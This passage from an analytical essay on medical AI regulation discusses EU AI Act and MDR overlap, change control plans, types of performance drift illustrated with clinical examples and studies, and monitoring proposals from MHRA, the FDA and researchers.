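They are right about the scope of the plans, but that scope is not clearly a fault. A reviewer can approve a change in advance only if someone can describe it, and reviewers have the most reason to examine changes that nobody foresaw. The harm comes when a good but unforeseen improvement waits a long time for review, and faster review would reduce that delay more than a broader plan would. Continuous learning is harder to handle because the company foresees that the program will change but not how. A plan for such a program could set limits on its performance without describing the changes.

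The proposal's other tool for such systems is the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited trial in which a company and regulators test new methods under agreed conditions. Freyer and colleagues think sandboxes are useful for adaptive algorithms but do not replace a route to market. They ask for guidance on changes that a plan does not cover, including the evidence a company needs and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

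### Minssen and his co-authors on the double regime

Aboy and colleagues, including Minssen, examined the AI Act's effect on medical devices in September 2024, before the joint guidance existed. They expected the device rules to apply 36 months after the Act entered into force, a timetable that is now out of date, but most of their concerns have held up better.

They worried first about double regulation. The AI Act lets a manufacturer keep one technical file and one quality system for both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), but requirements that look alike may still mean different things. For example, the MDR uses the term "change" where the AI Act uses "substantial modification", a mismatch that affects how planned changes are treated. They also judged that the Act requires substantially more documentation than the FDA does for devices on the 510(k) and De Novo routes. Many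 scholars share the concern about overlap. Of the 70 studies that Semedo and colleagues reviewed, 62 reported problems with the regulatory framework, including the overlap between the MDR and the AI Act. That count does not measure how many devices were delayed.

Aboy and colleagues warned that the AI Act would need far more notified-body capacity than the EU had managed to build under the MDR. The Commission's evaluation of the MDR still found capacity constraints in 2025. The 2026 regulation also clarifies that a notified body needs a designation under the AI Act covering the relevant type of AI system, so some of the 51 bodies may not be able to assess every AI device.

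When discussing capacity, they write that even Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, will require a notified body if they contain AI. This is wrong for ordinary Class I devices. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk only if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and device law already requires a third party to assess the product. An ordinary Class I device does not meet the second condition. MDCG and the Board confirm this in a table that marks such devices as neither needing a notified body nor meeting the conditions for high-risk status. The claim does hold for Class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments, because these need a notified body.

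The mistake matters little now, because the MDR puts most diagnostic software above Class I. It could matter more if the Commission's proposal passes, since that would make Class I the default for software. Freyer and colleagues doubt that many products would stay in Class I, because under the proposed wording even software for non-serious situations can fall into Class IIa.

Events have given mixed support to their criticism of static rules. Legislators amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, so the law can change, but the main result for devices was a delay. In *Europe strikes first*, Minssen bluntly told Busch (2024), "We were not necessarily best, but we were first." He conceded that the Act leaves room for new guidance, adaptive regulation and updates by the Commission, but doubted whether regulators across Europe had the capacity to use them. Late standards forced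 the 2026 postponement, which suggests that his doubt was reasonable.

The last concern, general-purpose models built into devices, bears most directly on change after approval. Minssen had already written about regulating ChatGPT and similar language models in medicine, in a 2023 *JAMA* article with Vayena and Cohen. Aboy and colleagues describe a device that diagnoses a condition from images using conventional machine learning. Its maker then adds a large language model, bought from another company, to support the device's reasoning and report the diagnosis in ordinary language. The language model was released without a particular purpose, but it is now part of a medical product. The MDR applies according to intended use, so it fits this combination badly.

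The language model's developer may also keep changing the model. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that retraining it can alter a device's clinical behaviour even when the hospital has done nothing. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the company that gives the model a medical purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, and the model's developer must supply the information that company needs. If the developer doesn't, the device company may be unable to force it to, so Khan and Saeed advise making the documentation a condition of purchase.

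A change control plan cannot do much about an update that someone else makes. The device company could insist on a fixed version of the model, or on notice and time for testing before each new version. Without such terms, the company may discover an update only when the device's outputs begin to look different.

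## Monitoring drift and the system around the algorithm

Advance plans cover the changes a company makes to its own program, but not changes at the hospital, such as new scanners, different patients or rewritten procedures. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for breast screening whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a small software update to the mammography machine, even though nobody had changed the AI.

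Cases like this support Babic and colleagues' argument, in the 2019 article that named the update problem, that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks of medical AI. Locking an algorithm doesn't stop its inputs, the patients or the definition of the disease from changing, and it prevents the program from adjusting when they do. Babic and colleagues therefore asked regulators to monitor continuously how devices perform in different settings. They even suggested that AI systems might one day monitor each other, according to *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk*, a summary from INSEAD, the business school where two of the four authors worked.

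"Misses" is slightly too strong a word, since an unreviewed update can hurt patients too. But a regulator who forbids every update still needs a way to find out whether the device works.

### How a locked algorithm goes wrong

The 2019 article names covariate shift, concept drift and instability as the main threats to reliability. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) illustrated each with medical cases in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

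*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs. A company might train a blood-glucose program on obese younger men at high risk of diabetes, and clinics might then use it for older men who are not obese but have the same risk. Diabetes is as common as before, but the patients differ from those in the training data. Rotalinti and colleagues also class the mammography update as covariate shift, because it changed the images and not the women.

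*Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose experts lower the level of HbA1c, a blood marker of long-term sugar levels, at which a patient counts as diabetic. A program that correctly cleared a patient last year would now miss her diabetes, even though her HbA1c level is the same. The 2025 paper at one point defines concept drift more broadly, as any change in the joint distribution of patients' features and outcomes, which would also include covariate shift. The narrower definition is more useful in practice because a hospital can look for covariate shift in the inputs alone, but it needs true diagnoses to find concept drift.

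*Instability* means that similar patients get very different outputs. Computer scientists express the opposite, stability, as the Lipschitz property: |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L × d(a, b), where f is the program's output, d measures how much patients a and b differ, and L is a constant. One example of instability is a skin-cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. It wrongly flags harmless moles more often in pale patients, so two people who are alike in every medically relevant way can get opposite answers. Testing for instability requires first deciding which differences between patients are relevant. Instability can be present from the first day, and locking the program preserves it.

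### When fewer patients are ill

A program can also become less useful while still passing the usual accuracy tests. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%, but the share of patients who are ill falls from 20% to 5%, perhaps because an epidemic has passed.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% ill | 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 45 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
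| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 32% |

The last row is sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of that product and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). After the change, the share of correct alerts fell from about two in three to about one in three, so a nurse who answers them all has good reason to start doubting them.

This is a change in prevalence rather than covariate shift, because ill patients look the same as before but there are fewer of them. Rotalinti and colleagues call it target drift, since what the program predicts has become rarer. A change control plan could easily overlook it. In the invented chest X-ray plan, the company tests every version on 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have a collapsed lung. The program would keep passing that test however rare collapsed lungs became on the ward.

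### Drift in a deployed algorithm

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top tenth of scores as high risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version, with its original coefficients, to records of 7.2 million veterans. They compared scores from 2016 to 2020 with what happened to the patients in the following year.

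At the start, 18.3% of the flagged patients were hospitalized or died within 90 days. By the end, 14.3% did, a drop that Kolla and colleagues equate to 18,288 more false positives. Almost all of the decline came with the COVID-19 pandemic, and they found no significant drift before it. Overall accuracy barely changed, so anyone monitoring only that measure would have missed the decline.

Nearly the whole decline is explained by a fall in the share of all patients with a bad outcome, from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same period. The algorithm caught about 48% of those patients in both years. The patients it caught made up 1.8% of all veterans, or 18% of the flagged tenth, at the start and 1.4%, or 14% of the flagged tenth, at the end. The algorithm was ranking patients about as well as before, but it still flagged a tenth of them when fewer were going to be hospitalized.

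Kolla and colleagues also point to shifts in the inputs, such as telehealth replacing office visits. But when they retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted, the drift was no smaller. They found instead that its predicted probabilities had become inaccurate for the patients at highest risk. The right remedy depends on the cause, because retraining does little for an algorithm that already ranks patients well, while a different cut-off might help.

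One of the administration's quality measures hid the problem. It tracks how many high-risk veterans receive a palliative care visit, and the figure looked steady, at 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. Among the veterans who got a visit, though, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%. (Some of them may have needed palliative care anyway, since "false positive" here means only that they stayed alive and out of hospital for 90 days.)

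A program can also perform worse in a hospital than in the company's tests without drifting. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of FDA-approved programs that look for blood clots in the lungs. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 94% in internal validation, compared with 89% and 88% on outside data. If a hospital measures a specificity of 88% in its second year of using a program, it needs a measurement from the first weeks of use to tell whether the program has deteriorated or always performed that way.

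### What incident reports miss

The FDA already collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving devices in a database called MAUDE. The 2025 study by Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. None of the reports gave the location of the event, which an investigator would want to know first if a program had failed at one hospital and not at others.

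Complete reports would not solve the problem, because drift shows up in groups and people file reports about individuals. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. Her result alone doesn't show a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly overestimating their risk, but a doctor treating one of them cannot see that.

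Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter on significant new training data and on changes in where and how hospitals use the device. They also propose that manufacturers compare pairs of similar patients to look for instability. They concede a weakness in this approach, which is that inputs can change without the manufacturer knowing. For example, the company behind the breast-screening AI might not have heard about an update to another company's mammography machine.

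### The system view

Even a correct alert helps nobody if staff ignore it. In their 2020 article, Gerke and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should assess the algorithm together with its users, workflow and institution, an approach they call the system view.

Their best evidence comes from older mammography software that marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. In the early 2000s, the US agency that runs Medicare used payments to encourage its use. A later study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that physicians performed no better with the software, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it.

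Gerke and colleagues also return to the FDA's bedside warning program, whose new version can raise the alarm 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable. The old version gave almost no advance warning. A nurse who responds to the new alarm may find a patient who looks fine and trust the next alert a little less. The update could then make care worse even if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. They have no data showing that this happens, and the extra minutes might just as well save lives. Tests on stored recordings can't settle the question, so someone has to try the new version with real staff.

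Under a full system view, regulators would approve an algorithm separately for each hospital, and possibly for named and trained users. They would look at staffing, how doctors there work, local liability law and what insurers pay for. Insurance matters because a doctor may be free to overrule a program on paper, but not in practice if the insurer reimburses only what the program recommends. The nearest precedent they find is the UK fertility regulator, which licenses individual clinics for mitochondrial replacement and then approves each patient separately. Approval would also stay provisional, even for a locked algorithm, because the hospital can change.

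Gerke and colleagues accept that the full version of their proposal would breach the principle that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. They also consider it out of reach for lack of expertise, resources and political support. The first steps they propose mostly place duties on the manufacturer, which the FDA does regulate. The agency could ask for fuller studies of how doctors and nurses react to the output, trials in the settings where hospitals will use the device, and statistics on how use changes over time. It has already required the maker of IDx-DR, the retinopathy program, to train users in taking good images.

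This answers the legal objection about as fully as possible. The FDA can make a company offer training, but it can't make a hospital put enough nurses on the night shift. Gerke and colleagues complain that expensive reviews discourage companies from improving their software, but they don't really address how the first steps would add to that expense by requiring a study of staff reactions for every significant update. It would make sense to require such studies only for updates that change what users see or when they see it, like the earlier alarm, and to let a company skip them when an update only corrects errors on images from a new scanner.

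Minssen did not co-write the 2019 or 2020 article, and his support for monitoring is mostly indirect. The contextual bias that he and his co-authors discussed in 2020 is a reason to check a program in the hospitals that use it, and their 2024 warning against static rules also supports monitoring. But he does not appear to have published a view on what to measure, who should measure it, or how large a decline should oblige a company to act.

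### Late diagnoses and treated patients

To measure sensitivity, a hospital has to know which patients were ill. Kolla and colleagues could wait 90 days and look up who had died or gone into hospital. Many diagnoses take longer to confirm, a problem that *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* calls "ground truth lag". It concludes that reassessment has to proceed in stages. Sometimes the hospital never finds out whether a patient was ill. If the X-ray program clears a patient, she will probably not get a CT scan, so a collapsed lung that the program missed may never be counted. A hospital could ask radiologists to recheck a random sample of cleared patients, but this would take up their time.

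Treatment can also make a program look less accurate than it is. Imagine that the bedside program correctly warns about 100 patients who would become unstable without treatment. Doctors treat them all, and 60 of them remain stable. A simple audit would count 60 false alarms and put the share of correct alerts at 40%, when the true figure is 100%. More effective treatment would lower the measured share further. If the company then retrained the program on these records, it would learn to treat the warning signs in those 60 patients as harmless.

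Every way of handling this problem has a drawback. Withholding alerts from some patients would give a fair comparison, but few hospitals would do that with a program they trust. Statisticians can instead compare treated with untreated patients, but doctors usually have reasons for leaving someone untreated that the records may not show. Checking the inputs avoids the problem because it doesn't require outcomes, but it can't detect concept drift.

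### AEGIS and the small hospital

AEGIS, the monitoring software by Afdideh and colleagues, takes this approach. Each time new data arrive, it assesses separately whether a retrained version is good enough to release and whether the version already in use is still safe. It can raise an alarm about the current version even when no better one is available. In the most extreme sepsis scenario, the researchers used deliberately corrupted data. The retrained version's sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the current version too.

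A test on real intensive-care patients from two hospitals was more informative than scenarios built to trigger an alarm, which show only that the rules work as written. The researchers drew 100 batches of patients from each hospital and tested whether AEGIS could detect that patients from the second differed from those at the first. At the threshold they had set in advance, it detected the difference in none of the second hospital's batches of 100 patients, 11% of its batches of 200, and all of its batches of 500. It raised no false alarms.

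In their second experiment, on brain-tumour scans, the program lost old skills as it gained new ones. From the seventh retraining to the eleventh, its score on newly arriving scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect outline of the tumour, but its score on a fixed test set fell from 0.74 to 0.71. AEGIS rejected every version after the seventh. Someone who monitored only the incoming scans would have seen one small dip and a higher score at the end.

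AEGIS has not run in a working hospital. The study used stored data, and in the sepsis part the inputs summarised each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so the program was not truly predicting anything. AEGIS also checks only for covariate shift, one input at a time.

Small hospitals would struggle to collect batches of 500 patients. A unit that admits ten suitable patients a week would need almost a year for one batch. Measuring sensitivity directly is no easier. If 5% of those 500 patients are ill, the hospital has only 25 cases, and a program that finds 23 of them could have a true sensitivity between about 75% and 98%. Hiring a statistician wouldn't solve the shortage of patients, and many small hospitals couldn't hire one.

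Manufacturers are better placed to do the counting, because they can combine data from many sites. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers track drift while hospitals monitor whether the program is safe in their own workflow, though it warns that separate data systems may make this difficult. Pooled data can also hide local problems. A faulty scanner at one clinic can go unnoticed in an average over 200 hospitals, so the manufacturer would need to check sites individually wherever they have enough cases.

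### What regulators have tried

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested how monitoring and change plans might fit together, but only in discussion. On 11 February 2026, its regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock programme, held a workshop where regulators, clinicians, companies and academics worked through three real products: a language model that summarises patient notes, a program that sorts skin lesions in pharmacies, and a research tool for inherited eye disease. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records their views and is not agency policy.

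The participants saw monitoring as the way to find out what is happening and a change plan as an agreed way to respond. A plan could set a level of drift at which retraining starts or stops. They thought a company should not use a plan for any change it can't adequately monitor, but they did not define adequate monitoring. If performance changes for a reason outside the product, as with the mammography update, they expected that the plan would not apply and that ordinary surveillance or the hospital would have to deal with the problem.

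Each product was hard to monitor for a different reason. Any one clinic would use the eye-disease tool on few patients, and the genetic tests that would confirm its answers can take a long time. The skin program has too little British training data on darker skin, so a good average could hide poor results for some patients. Clinicians check every summary the note summariser produces, but the participants doubted that clinicians would keep checking carefully once they trusted it. They suggested watching for shorter review times and fewer quality ratings. Shorter times could also mean that clinicians had become quicker, so a hospital would also need stronger evidence, such as whether clinicians catch known errors planted in a few test summaries.

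The FDA has mostly asked questions so far. Its January 2025 draft guidance urged manufacturers to plan for monitoring after sale, including how to detect and respond to changes in performance. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, thought the agency might later require such plans in applications. The FDA's later *Request For Public Comment*, open until 1 December 2025, asked which measurements, data sources and triggers people were using, and how users affect performance over time. It sought methods already used at scale in clinics and stated that it proposed no change in policy. The question about users is a partial step towards the system view, because it concerns behaviour the agency does not regulate.

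In August 2026 the FDA returned to the topic of monitoring in its discussion paper on generative AI devices. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

The FDA took a more practical step at the end of the year. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the agency has commissioned a system to track AI devices after sale, apparently from the patient-safety organisation ECRI. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are now available, and regulators have had no central way to follow how they perform. If the system collects results from many hospitals, it could detect declines that no single hospital has enough cases to reveal. Those hospitals would still have to find out which patients were really ill.
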